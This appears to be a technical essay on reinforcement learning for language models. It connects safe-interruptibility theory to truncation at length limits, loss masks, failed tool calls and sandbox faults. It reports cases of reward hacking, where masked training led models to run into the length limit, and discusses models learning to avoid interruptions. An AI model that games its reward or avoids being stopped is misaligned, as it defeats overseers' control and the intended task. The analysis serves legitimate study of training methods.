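| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.4% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 92.1% | 91.5% |

The differences are small except for the 5.5-point gap on Countdown, which is larger than chance would usually produce in a test of about 1,000 problems. The PPO results matter more for the dispute because PPO estimates a value at every token. PPO scored 81.9% with DeepSeek-Math-7B and 91.8% with Qwen3-8B, no better than GRPO, so token-level values brought no visible benefit, at least on school mathematics.

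Samineni and colleagues also found that wrong answers grew much longer during training on Countdown, both under GRPO and under fine-tuning on right and wrong answers, but not under fine-tuning on right answers alone. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to dividing a penalty by the length of the answer, which makes the penalty smaller for each token of a long wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, but neither the bandit nor the token-level MDP requires the division.

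The toy example shows why the argument is inconclusive. Its states are also just lists of actions, and its only reward comes at the end, yet Q-learning values "long" at 0.9 and Sarsa values it at 0.45, which could not happen in a bandit. The first assumption makes the states a branching tree, but a tree can still contain successive choices. The second assumption, that every token receives equal credit, describes GRPO and not the decision problem. Samineni and colleagues are right that GRPO makes almost no use of the token-level structure, but another learner could make more use of it.

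Research on credit assignment, which means working out which actions caused an outcome, supports this. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that works for shorter answers. In a run with many turns, though, a single wrong tool call near the start gives dozens of correct later actions the same penalty. Zhang's survey covers 56 methods for assigning credit more finely, 21 of them for reasoning and most of the rest for agents. It does not rank them, and the number of methods does not show that they work better than GRPO. Samineni and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which some sentences of a solution influenced the final answer much more than others.

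Zhang defines the credit of an action as the difference in average reward between two copies of a run, both restored to the exact state before the action, where one takes the action and the other takes an alternative. This comparison makes no sense if the whole answer is one action. The result also depends on how the run continues. In the toy example, the credit for "long" compared with "short" is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3 if the operator doesn't interrupt during the comparison, and 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15 if the operator keeps stopping answers. Both values are correct, but they measure different things, and safe interruptibility requires the first.

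Zhang also proves that the text of past runs may not reveal even the sign of the credit. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines the agent's action, and every observed run earns 1. The other action might have earned 0 after heads and 1 after tails, or the other way round. The records would look the same in both cases, but the action taken after heads is better on average in the first case and worse in the second. If the records omit something that influenced both the action and the reward, more data of the same kind will not help.

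Rafailov and colleagues give a different argument for the token-level MDP. They prove that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and treats each answer as a single action, can also be derived token by token. In that derivation, a language model's raw scores for the next token are the optimal Q-values for some reward function, if the objective penalizes moving away from the original model.

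Rafailov and colleagues' result holds for any language model, however it was trained, so it gives token-level values a precise meaning even for a method designed as a bandit. But it does not make a language model trained with GRPO indifferent to interruptions, because the theorems depend on how a learner obtains its values. After training with the operator, the model would favour "short", and its scores would be optimal for a reward function that also favours "short".

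### The 2016 assumptions on a tree of tokens

The theorems need a sequence of choices, which the token-level MDP provides. Their guarantees may still not apply to a real answer, because its tree is far larger than the toy example's.

| Assumption in the 2016 theorems | Token-level MDP with a verifiable reward |
|---|---|
| Finitely many states and actions | Holds if there is a length limit |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | Fails within an answer, because text only grows; holds across answers if training keeps drawing every prompt |
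| Rewards stay within fixed limits | Holds, since they are 0 or 1 |
| The discount factor is below 1 | Usually fails, since it is 1 |
| A separate table entry for each state and action | Fails, because a neural network shares its weights between texts |
| Learning rates that add up to infinity, with squares that do not | Fails in practice, because almost no entry would receive a second update |
| The agent takes every action in every state infinitely often | Fails |
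| θ stays below 1 and tends to 1 | Depends on the interruption; in the toy example θ stays at 0.5 |
| Interruptions depend only on the current state | Holds if they depend only on the text so far |
| The reward is correct for the task | Holds as far as the verifier is reliable |

The discount factor is the least serious of the failures. In a tree with a length limit, the estimates can settle without discounting, starting with the last tokens and moving back to the first. Adding a discount to satisfy the theorem would teach the language model to guess. With a factor of 0.999, a reward 1,000 tokens away is multiplied by 0.37, and a worked solution of that length would be worth 0.33 even without an operator.

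Exploration is the serious failure, because most texts in the tree never occur in training, and nearly all of those that do occur, except texts only a few tokens long, occur once. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens allow 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different full-length answers. Even the answers that the language model favours hardly ever recur. If each token it writes has a probability of 0.9, a 1,000-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶.

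The schedules that Orseau and Armstrong propose do not solve this. Even with both constants set to 1, their first schedule guarantees each of m actions only about ln(N)/m tries on average in N visits to a state. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would take about e^100,000 visits to guarantee each token one try on average.

Reinforcement learning works on language models because a neural network can apply what it learned from one text to similar ones, so it does not need to visit every text. The convergence proofs do not cover this generalisation, so they do not apply to language models, even those trained with Q-learning.

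The effect of a single update carries over to a tree of any size. The central equation in El Mhamdi and colleagues' condition concerns one update at a time, so we can check it without exploring the whole tree. If the current estimates for the second step are 0.9 and 0, Q-learning's target for "long" is 0.9 whether or not the operator intervenes, while Sarsa's target is 0 after a forced stop.

A correct update rule can still fail for lack of data. Suppose the operator stops 90% of long answers and the language model writes only ten of them. The chance that the operator stops all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If that happens, Q-learning never updates its initial estimate for "finish", and its value for "long" depends on that initial estimate.

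### Three questions about each interruption

The events that interrupt language-model training differ from the toy operator's interruptions in timing, frequency and what the program records. What a learner can learn from each event depends on the answers to three questions.

1. **Where does the change enter?** If it replaces the chosen token before that token joins the text, it is an action modification, and Q-learning can keep the value of 0.9. If it changes what follows the token, or the reward, Q-learning learns 0.45 like every other method.
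2. **Does training ever observe the uninterrupted course?** With stops half the time, it does. If the operator stopped every long answer, the data could not distinguish a solution that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 10% of the time.
3. **Which tokens does the update credit?** It may credit the tokens that the language model chose, the tokens that ended up in the text, or only some of them. As in the two-state example, leaving out the forced "stop" is not enough, because "long" still receives the reward of 0.

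## Answers cut off at a length limit

Long answers take time and computing power, so developers set a maximum number of tokens per answer during training. When an answer reaches the limit, generation stops, usually before the model has written its result, and the verifier gives a reward of 0. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a limit of 3,072 tokens cut off about a tenth of the answers early in training. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training that started from a model that already wrote long solutions, and a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off about 40% of that model's answers.

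### Three descriptions of the same cutoff

A length limit fits the 2016 theorems most closely when it is described as a forced end token. Once the text contains 8,000 tokens, the program replaces the token the model chose with an end-of-sequence token. The environment and the reward don't change, so this is an interruption in the theorems' sense. The interruption also depends only on the current state, because the state is the text so far, and its length can be counted.

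But the theorems require θ to stay below 1, and at a length limit θ is 1 because no answer continues to token 8,001. At that point Q-learning updates only its estimate for the end-of-sequence token, which settles at 0 for an unfinished answer. Its estimates for all other tokens keep their starting values. If these are 0, the learner treats every unfinished text that reaches the limit as worthless. If they are 1, the learner values reaching the limit above any answer that is sometimes wrong, so it reaches the limit every time. The Q-learning theorem does not apply because the outcome depends on the starting values. A neural network would estimate the missing values from shorter texts, and training would never check those estimates.

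A developer could restore the theorem's condition on θ by letting one answer in twenty run to a much higher limit, which corresponds to θ = 0.95. Most training programs, however, apply the same limit to every answer in a batch.

The limit can also count as the end of the episode, and so as part of the environment, as in *Bellman Policy Optimization*. An unfinished text at the limit is then worth 0, and this is the correct value for Q-learning to learn.

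Finally, one can leave the answer uncut and change the reward so that any answer longer than the limit earns 0. This suits the contextual bandit, which has no step at which to stop the answer. The theorems don't cover this case because they hold the reward fixed.

| Description | What changes | What Q-learning learns about running past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forced end token | the executed token | nothing; the starting estimate remains |
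| End of the episode | the state transition | it is worth 0 |
| Zero reward for long answers | the reward | it is worth 0 |

All three descriptions give the same average policy-gradient update. They differ only in whether the model's choices at and beyond the limit count as part of the answer. Those choices cannot change the reward, which is always 0, so their contributions cancel out on average, as a constant baseline's do. The tokens before the limit receive a return of 0 under all three.

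### A task that ends and a task cut short

This problem came up in reinforcement learning before the method was applied to language models. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) distinguishes two kinds of time limit. In some tasks, such as collecting as many objects as possible in one minute, the limit is part of the task. The agent then needs to know how much time is left, because the same position is worth less near the end. Other tasks have no natural end, and the limit is there only to make training more convenient. For example, a simulated robot should learn to walk indefinitely, but the simulator restarts it after 1,000 steps.

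In the second case, the learner should not treat the restart as the end of all reward. Pardo and colleagues let it bootstrap from the last state it reached. The target for the last step is

$$r_t \;\text{ if the task has ended}, \qquad r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \;\text{ if only the time has run out}$$

With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, every state has a value of about 100 for a robot that walks well. Treating a restart as the end of the task would give the last step before it a target of 1 instead of about 100.

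In the toy example with a guess and a worked solution, this correction would credit an unfinished solution with 0.9, the estimated value of its text, instead of 0. GRPO has no such estimate, and adding a value network would not be enough, because the learner never sees what follows a text that has reached the limit. The walking robot passes through the same positions in the middle of other episodes, so the learner sees what usually follows them. A text can only grow, however, so one of 8,000 tokens occurs only at the limit.

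Training first produces data on continuations past a length limit when developers raise that limit. They train many reasoning models in stages with increasing limits, for example 8K, 16K and 24K tokens. Each time the limit rises, the value of a partial answer near the old limit jumps, although the text looks the same.

### Finishing more often or answering better

He and colleagues show that a model can respond to a length limit in two ways. Since a truncated answer earns 0, only finished answers contribute to the average reward. For a prompt x, let F(x) be the probability that the model finishes within the limit T. Multiplying and dividing by F(x) gives

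$$\sum_{|y| \le T} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;=\; F(x) \sum_{|y| \le T} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{F(x)}\, r(x,y) \;=\; F(x)\, R(x)$$

The fractions in the second sum are the probabilities of the finished answers, rescaled to add up to 1, so R(x) is the accuracy among finished answers. The overall objective is the average of F(x)R(x) over the prompts, and training can increase it by raising either factor.

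In the toy example, suppose the model chooses each route half the time and the limit cuts off half of the long answers. It then finishes 75% of its answers and 70% of those are right, so its average reward is 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525.

He et al. observed both responses, one after the other, when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a limit of 8K tokens. Over the first 100 steps, overall training accuracy rose, mainly because fewer answers were truncated, while accuracy among finished answers fell sharply. Accuracy among finished answers began to recover only after that. The early fall could mean the model reasoned less carefully, but some of it may be a selection effect, because answers to hard problems that used to hit the limit now finished and were more often wrong.

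By the end of this stage, the model averaged about 5,400 tokens per answer on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, down from about 12,500 before training. Both averages come from tests with a limit of 32K tokens, so the 8K training limit did not shorten these answers directly. Accuracy stayed about the same.

A model that had learned to write short answers could still write long ones later. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained one model with a 16K limit throughout and another with an 8K limit for 540 steps, then 16K. The second model's answers grew longer and more accurate immediately after the change, and it caught up with the first within about 500 steps. Both reached about 60% on AIME 2024, and the shorter answers saved around 100 hours of training over 1,000 steps.

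Two later papers report the same fall in truncation. In the *PAEC* experiments, the share of answers cut off dropped quickly from a tenth and stayed low, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the limit puts "implicit selection pressure" on long answers. In *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a study of why reasoning models write "wait" so often, truncation fell from 23.3% to 18.6% over 400 training steps with a limit of 8,192 tokens, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. If truncated answers count as wrong, accuracy among finished answers rose from about 57% to about 84%. In that run, the model improved mostly by answering better. The share of a gain that comes from brevity therefore varies, and is probably largest early in training and when the limit is tight.

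### Leaving truncated answers out of the update

A wrong answer and a good answer that ran out of room both earn 0. Developers have therefore tried to remove truncated answers from the update with a loss mask. With GRPO they have to decide whether these answers still count towards the group's mean reward. He and colleagues compared three schemes:

- **No mask.** Truncated answers count as wrong.
- **Mask after the mean.** Truncated answers count towards the mean and standard deviation of the group, but their own advantage is then set to 0.
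- **Mask before the mean.** The program removes truncated answers first and computes the mean and standard deviation from the finished ones.

This detail changes the mean reward in the toy example. If the length limit, instead of the operator, cuts off 10 of the 20 long answers in the earlier group of 40, the 30 finished answers include 12 correct short ones and 9 correct long ones. The mean reward is 21/40 = 0.525 over all answers and 21/30 = 0.7 over the finished ones.

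To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the division by the standard deviation and treat the choice of route as the only thing the model learns. With both routes equally likely, a long answer moves the model towards "long" by half its advantage, and a short answer moves it away by half its advantage. Averaging over all 40 answers gives these updates:

| Scheme | Baseline | Average advantage of the long answers in the update | Average advantage of the short answers | Update towards "long" |
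|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 0.75 | +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.075 |
| No mask | 0.525 | −0.075 | +0.075 | −0.0375 |
| Mask after the mean | 0.525 | +0.375 | +0.075 | about +0.028 |
| Mask before the mean | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.05 |

Without a mask, the model learns to guess. Either mask reverses the direction, although neither restores the full +0.075.

The split into finishing and accuracy explains the differences. By the product rule, the gradient of F·R is

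$$\nabla (F R) = R\,\nabla F + F\,\nabla R$$

In the example, the first term is −0.0875, because choosing "long" makes the model finish less often. The second term is +0.05, because long answers are more accurate when they finish. Their sum, −0.0375, is the unmasked update. Masking before the mean removes the first term and leaves +0.05. Masking after the mean multiplies the first term by the share of truncated answers, which is a quarter here. This reduces the first term to about −0.022 and makes the total about +0.028.

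Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, proved the corresponding results for PPO with a perfectly accurate critic. If the program removes truncated answers from both policy and critic training, training maximises reward among finished answers and gives the policy no direct incentive to finish. If the critic still trains on truncated answers, part of that incentive remains. Their proof treats the whole answer as one action, and they note that the first result need not hold when the critic estimates a value at every token.

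In the toy example, the unmasked update discourages long answers when the limit cuts off more than one third of them, the same threshold as with the operator's stops. With the mask after the mean, and both routes equally likely, the threshold rises to two thirds. With the mask before the mean, there is no threshold. Even if the limit cut off 90% of long answers, the few that finished would earn a higher average reward than the guesses, and the model would learn to choose "long" every time. Its accuracy among finished answers would rise to 90% while its average reward fell to 0.09.

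### Masks in practice

He et al. saw this in their runs with an 8K limit. When they applied the mask before taking the mean, accuracy among finished answers rose, but more and more answers hit the limit and overall accuracy fell. They call this "a form of reward hacking". When they applied the mask after taking the mean, overall accuracy rose. Accuracy among finished answers fell sharply at first, as it did without a mask, and answers shortened more slowly than without one.

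The toy example gives the same pattern if the worked solution is only slightly better than the guess, say right 70% of the time. The update towards "long" is then about −0.063 without a mask, −0.003 with the mask applied after taking the mean, and +0.017 with the mask applied before.

All three schemes gave the same final accuracy when He and colleagues tested them on AIME 2024 with a 32K-token limit, so the team used no mask for the models it released. They suggest that masking before taking the mean may have stopped helping because it left fewer answers to learn from as truncation increased.

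Zhou and colleagues found the same failure at a much higher limit. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on programming problems with PPO and a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they removed truncated answers from the training of both the policy and the critic, the share of truncated answers approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. When they kept truncated answers in the training of both, the reward collapsed several times. The best of the three methods removed them only from the policy's training and trained the critic on every answer, but two of three runs with this method collapsed in a later comparison.

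The scheme's best test scores were also mixed. Compared with unmasked PPO, it gained 1.0 points on programming and 2.3 on web search but lost 3.3 on AIME 2024. Training became stable only after Zhou and colleagues also changed how the critic learns from noisy rewards, so masking the policy's update is at most part of a solution.

### Which answers the limit cuts off

In the toy example, interruptions hit long answers at random, so the long answers that finish are a representative sample of all long answers. A real length limit cuts off the longest answers, which tend to be responses to harder problems or attempts that have gone wrong.

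Suppose again that 10 of the 20 long answers finish and 9 of these are right. If the other 10 would have been right half the time, the long route is worth 0.7, not the 0.9 measured on finished answers. If they were stuck repeating themselves and would never have finished, it is worth 0.45, and guessing is better. Masking before the mean gives +0.05 towards "long" in both cases, because the finished answers are the same. Armstrong described this bias for deleted episodes, and the independence condition in El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof rules out such cases.

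Harder problems also lose more of their answers. If a limit cuts off 13 of the 16 answers to a hard problem, masking those 13 before computing the mean reward leaves three. Even if each of the three has a 50% chance of being right, they are all right or all wrong a quarter of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to the update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide based on failed training runs, describes a run that stalled in this way. Good solutions routinely hit the limit, so the mask discarded most of the batch and left too few answers per group for their rewards to differ. The training program gave no warning. Raising the limit fixed the stall.

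Masking should therefore help when the limit cuts off good reasoning and do little when it cuts off hopeless attempts. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this with an 8-billion-parameter model. Masking clearly improved accuracy with an 8K-token limit but made little difference at 20K. Many of the answers that reached 20K tokens were repetitive or would not have ended by themselves, whereas the 8K limit cut off more answers that were still reasoning productively.

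*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without masks at four successive length limits. Masking gave a clear benefit at 8K, where the limit initially cut off about 30% of the answers. The benefit was smaller at 16K and had almost vanished at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without a mask was better. The scores below, in percent, are from that last stage. LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems.

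| Test | With mask, 32K room | No mask, 32K room | With mask, 64K room | No mask, 64K room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The differences on AIME are small. Liu, Yang and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.7 points for a single AIME 2024 score, so a gap of 1.2 could be due to chance. The gap of about three points on the newer programming problems is more convincing.

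These results conflict with those of He and colleagues, who saw no benefit from masking at 8K. The starting models and the training problems differed, and the effect may also depend on whether truncated answers count towards the mean. *DAPO* (2025) is another exception, because masking helped even with a high limit. Its training originally gave truncated answers a punitive reward, which could penalise sound reasoning merely for its length. Masking these answers raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%.

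Some developers look for a compromise between masking every truncated answer and masking none. *DAPO* also introduces a penalty that begins before the limit. With |y| for the length of the answer, the training program adds

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - |y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384 < |y| \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & |y| > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5. Adding this penalty, after the mask and one other change, raised the score from 38% to 41%. It makes brevity an explicit part of the reward and gives the model a gradual signal instead of a sudden loss at the limit.

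*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), on training models to write code, masks a fixed proportion of qualifying truncated answers. An answer qualifies if the checker has not marked it incorrect and its last 128 tokens do not repeat the 128 before them. This was more stable than masking every truncated answer or none. Masking a larger proportion made answers grow faster towards the limit and become less varied, and performance peaked sooner but at a lower level. Masking 30% of the qualifying answers lengthened answers almost as fast as masking all of them.

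### Agents that run out of turns

A language model that uses tools can also run out of turns. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages. About 10–15% of the runs ended without a valid answer because they exceeded the limit on tokens or turns. Zeng and colleagues applied the mask after the mean, keeping these runs in the advantage computation but masking them from the loss.

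By the calculation above, this removes all but about 10–15% of the pressure to finish early. Some of that pressure is useful, since an agent has to answer eventually. But Zeng and colleagues were also trying to correct agents' habit of answering after too few searches. An unmasked penalty would probably have strengthened that habit, because an agent can always avoid the turn limit by answering sooner.

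### Is brevity avoidance or part of the task?

The mechanism is the same as for the warehouse robot that learns to stay indoors. Under the 2016 definition, the test is how well the model would do without the limit. Masking before the mean passes this test in the toy example because the model learns to choose the worked solution. The same model fails if judged by the reward it earns under the limit, because its answers keep getting cut off.

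Which standard is right depends on whether the limit will still apply when people use the model. If it will, the limit is part of the task, and a model that finishes in time has learned the task correctly. The limit is also entirely predictable. It is more like the nightly shutdown that Orseau and Armstrong excluded from their theorems, which an agent should prepare for, than like a person stepping in unexpectedly. A model that only writes text cannot move the limit or switch it off, so it can avoid being cut off only by finishing sooner, which also saves its users time and money.

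If developers plan to raise the limit later, brevity can be the kind of distortion that the theorems are about. The evidence suggests that any loss of accuracy is usually small and temporary. The model that He and colleagues trained at 8K kept its accuracy when it was allowed 32K. In Liu, Yang and colleagues' experiment, an 8K stage shortened answers from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%, even though the test allowed 32K tokens. But after further training at 16K the model reached 56.7%, compared with 51.8% for a model that had skipped the 8K stage. Liu, Yang and colleagues suspect that the tight limit taught the model to reason concisely, which left it more room for hard problems later.

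In these experiments, learning to be brief mostly seems to be ordinary learning of how to do a task within a length limit. The toy example shows a worse case that could occur, in which the model can be brief only by guessing. A developer can tell the two cases apart by testing the model with a much higher limit than it had in training and comparing its accuracy with that of the model before training.

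## Tool calls that fail

After a failed tool call, the model can usually read the error message and try something else, whereas a length limit ends the answer. What the model learns from failed calls depends on how tools fit into the text and on whether the model caused the failure.

### How a tool call enters the text

A tool call is text in a fixed format. To search for a flight, for example, the model writes the name of the search tool, the two cities and the date. A program outside the model, often called the harness, recognises the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from there.

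Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, write such a run as a sequence

$$(a_1, e_1, a_2, e_2, \dots)$$

where each $a$ stands for tokens that the model wrote and each $e$ for tokens that came back from the environment. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where the model writes Python code and reads its output. A run averaged about 42 turns and 11,000 tokens.

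A loss mask excludes the environment's tokens from the update because the model did not generate them. These tokens still influence what the model generates afterwards, and therefore the final reward.

### An error message is a state transition

Every token of a failed call enters the text as the model sampled it, and the environment then responds with an error message. Nothing has replaced the model's choice, so the failure is a state transition, not an interruption as the theorems define it. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa offer no protection here, because both learn values that fit the environment's real transitions, including failures.

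Suppose 30% of web searches fail, and the rest lead to the right answer 90% of the time. A local database always responds and leads to the right answer 80% of the time. If a failed search uses up the model's last turn, searching leads to the right answer 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the time, so every method learns to use the database. If the model still has time to try the database after a failed search, searching first leads to the right answer 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87% of the time and is the better choice.

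The methods can differ during training. Q-learning values the text after the error message by the best next action, so its estimate reaches 0.87 once it has learned the value of using the database. A policy gradient credits the search with whatever the current model achieves after the error. If the model still gives up at that point, the credit is 0.63, and training may discourage searching before the model has learned to recover.

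Avoiding an unreliable tool is usually right, because the tool will be just as unreliable when people use the model. Avoiding the tool is a mistake only if the failures come from the training set-up and will not occur later.

*The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that error text from failed calls also makes the rest of a run less likely to succeed when it stays in the history. A reward based only on the final result is the same for a success with no failed calls as for one with many. The paper therefore adds a second advantage to GRPO, computed by comparing how well the calls executed in each run of a group. This advantage still ranks the runs when all of them succeed or all of them fail.

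### Random failures during training

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how many tool failures training can tolerate. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip with six search tools that query a local database. During training, each tool call had a fixed probability of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They varied this probability from 0% to 10% and changed nothing else. They then tested the trained models with no tool failures.

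Failure rates up to 5% changed the share of test tasks solved only slightly. At 10%, that share and every other measure fell clearly, and training was slower and less steady. In the paper's main experiments, the same 3-billion-parameter model, trained with the same reward and no injected failures, solved 48.2% of the test tasks. Wu and colleagues also trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but not in this experiment, so the results do not show whether larger models are less affected by failures.

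Small failure rates add up over a run. Wu and colleagues prepared their models with example solutions that averaged about nine tool calls. Over nine calls, at least one call fails in 37% of runs if the failure rate is 5%, and in 61% if it is 10%. Wu and colleagues think the higher rate left too few successful runs to learn from. This is plausible, because a plan succeeds only if it meets every requirement and takes all its details from tool results.

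The wording of the message may also have mattered. It described the tool as unavailable, although a second attempt would have worked at least 90% of the time. The prompt told the model to treat all tool output as authoritative and complete, so the model had little reason to try again.

Like the 2016 definition, the failure-free test measures how well a policy performs once the disturbances stop. But all six tools failed equally often, so the model had no reason to prefer one tool to another. The experiment shows the damage done by noise, but it provides little evidence about whether a model learns to avoid a particular tool.

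Some developers add failures on purpose, to teach models to recover. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, collected 177,700 tool results from nine public benchmarks and found that 24,510 of them, about 14%, were errors. They sorted these into eight families and injected similar errors into training:

$$o_{t+1}^{\text{train}} = \begin{cases} J(o_{t+1}) & \text{with probability } p \\ o_{t+1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

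Here $o_{t+1}$ is the tool's true result, and J replaces it with an error the tool could plausibly return. The replacement happens after the call, so it doesn't change the model's action. Dong and colleagues built practice environments this way, and kept a task with injected errors only if an agent could still recover and solve it.

In the reinforcement learning stage, each GRPO group contains mostly clean runs and a few disturbed ones, all compared with the same mean reward. A run that recovers from an error and succeeds therefore earns the same advantage as a clean success. In the disturbed runs, every call is equally likely to produce an error, so some pressure to make fewer calls probably remains.

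### Faults in the training system

Other failures come from faults in the training system. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes what happened when the KwaiKAT team trained an earlier version of its coding agent. Training often crashed, and the reward rose slowly. The team first suspected the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. It then audited a sample of early runs and found that about 16% contained at least one failure of the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which a run takes place.

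Many of these faults had mundane causes. The machines hosting the sandboxes downloaded so many large software packages that their disks were about 95% full at peak times. Constant clean-up slowed the machines down, and timeouts invalidated 6–7% of runs. Deleting packages earlier reduced this to below 1%. A separate bug gave the verifier the wrong system settings, which corrupted its verdict on another 6–7% of samples. In the worst cases, a single sandbox error left the model with empty tool results for about 40 steps.

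After the repairs, the overall error rate fell from 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about one-tenth as often. The team also changed other parts of its training, so the repairs may not account for all of the improvement.

A timeout changes what happens after the model's action, whereas a wrong verdict changes the reward, which the theorems assume to be correct. With GRPO, a false success is especially harmful on a hard task, because a rare success has a large advantage. If a false success were the only success in a group of 32 runs, the size that Pu and colleagues used, its advantage would be about 5.6 and that of each correctly scored failure about −0.18, so the update would strongly reinforce a wrong answer.

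### Deciding who caused a fault

Repairs never remove every fault, so the training program needs a rule for runs that still have faults. Choosing this rule is difficult because a model that can run any code can cause nearly every fault that the infrastructure can. It can write an infinite loop, use up the memory or overload a service.

Pu and colleagues give such runs a reward of 0, like any other failure. They excuse a run only when the server software marks the fault as its own, for example because a process died or another run used up the shared memory. The training program removes excused runs before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so the group becomes smaller.

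This part of a training system can matter as much as the algorithm. Before Pu and colleagues stabilised their servers and introduced the rule, similar training runs levelled off at about 47% of AppWorld tasks solved. Afterwards, runs with comparable recipes reached 73–74%. The researchers cannot say how much of the gain came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer runs.

In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) train agents through complete commercial and open-source harnesses, each running in a remote sandbox. They discard runs with explicit sandbox failures, such as connection errors or a sandbox that does not start, and exclude them from both the advantage calculation and the update.

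*Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes faults in the verifier rather than in tools that the model calls. The model, iCoder-27B, writes hardware designs and programs for graphics processors, and an AI agent ran most of its development. Compilers crashed, simulations timed out and test files were missing, so the agent drew up a closed list of infrastructure errors. After a listed error, the training program repeats the check. If the check fails again, the program marks the answer as unjudged and removes it. Any error not on the list counts against the model.

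Repeating the check is better than removing the answer, because it gives the reward the answer would have earned without the fault. Repeating it is easy when the fault comes after the answer is complete. When a tool fails in the middle of a run, the program would first have to restore the files and services to their earlier state.

The verifier also made errors in the model's favour. Some test programs stopped before finishing their checks, and the training program counted them as passes because they had reported no failure. The agent changed the rule so that only an explicit pass earns a reward.

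### Removing faulty runs before or after averaging

All three teams remove excused runs before computing the group's averages. The order matters when faults affect some kinds of run more than others. For example, long runs have more opportunities for a fault to occur.

Suppose a server fault ends a run with a probability of 1% at every step, whatever the model does. A thorough run of 50 steps then finishes 60.5% of the time, and a quick run of 10 steps finishes 90.4% of the time. Finished thorough runs are right 65% of the time and finished quick ones 60%. The model chooses each kind half the time. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average advantages are as follows, with removed runs counting as 0:

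| Treatment of faulty runs | Mean reward | Thorough runs | Quick runs | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults occur | 0.625 | +0.025 | −0.025 | thorough |
| Score them 0 | 0.468 | −0.075 | +0.075 | quick |
| Average first, then remove | 0.468 | +0.110 | +0.119 | quick |
| Remove first, then average | 0.620 | +0.018 | −0.018 | thorough |

If the program averages the rewards before removing the failed runs, the false zeros lower the mean, and every remaining run looks better than it should. Quick runs are removed less often, so they benefit more. If faults affected all runs equally, the order of these two steps would not change the average direction of the update, though it would still change how noisy the update is.

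Wu and colleagues average first for runs that exceed the length limit, which preserves part of the pressure to finish. This makes sense because the model can influence the length of a run, unlike a random server crash.

Another option is to give a faulty run the group's mean reward, so that its own advantage is 0. Yang and colleagues rejected this because it makes the rewards look less varied than they are. Suppose three of eight runs are right, three are wrong and two are faulty and have no verdict. Without the faulty runs, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the faulty runs receive the mean of 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.43 and the advantages grow to about ±1.15, so the program would make larger updates on the groups with the most faults.

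Yang and colleagues mark unjudged answers with a reward of −1, which the training program must not treat as an ordinary reward. If it did, each unjudged answer in the same example would have an advantage of −1.44, and each wrong answer only −0.16.

### Excusing a fault that the model caused

Removing a run is right only if the model did not cause the fault. Suppose a program that loads all its data at once crashes half the time and is right in 80% of the other runs, so it succeeds 40% of the time overall. A more careful program never crashes and is right 70% of the time. If the server software wrongly labels the crashes as server faults, training removes those runs, and the model learns to write the program that crashes because its success rate in the remaining runs is 80%, higher than the careful program's 70%.

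The training curve would not show this, because the mean reward of the remaining runs would approach 0.8 while the share of tasks solved fell towards 0.4. Masking truncated answers before computing the mean has the same weakness.

Pu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and know of no exact way to attribute faults. They did not record how many runs their rule excluded, so the size of its effect is unknown. They suggest retraining with every excluded run scored as a failure, which would put an upper limit on the effect. As a simpler safeguard, Yang and colleagues' procedure stops training when too many answers are unjudged.

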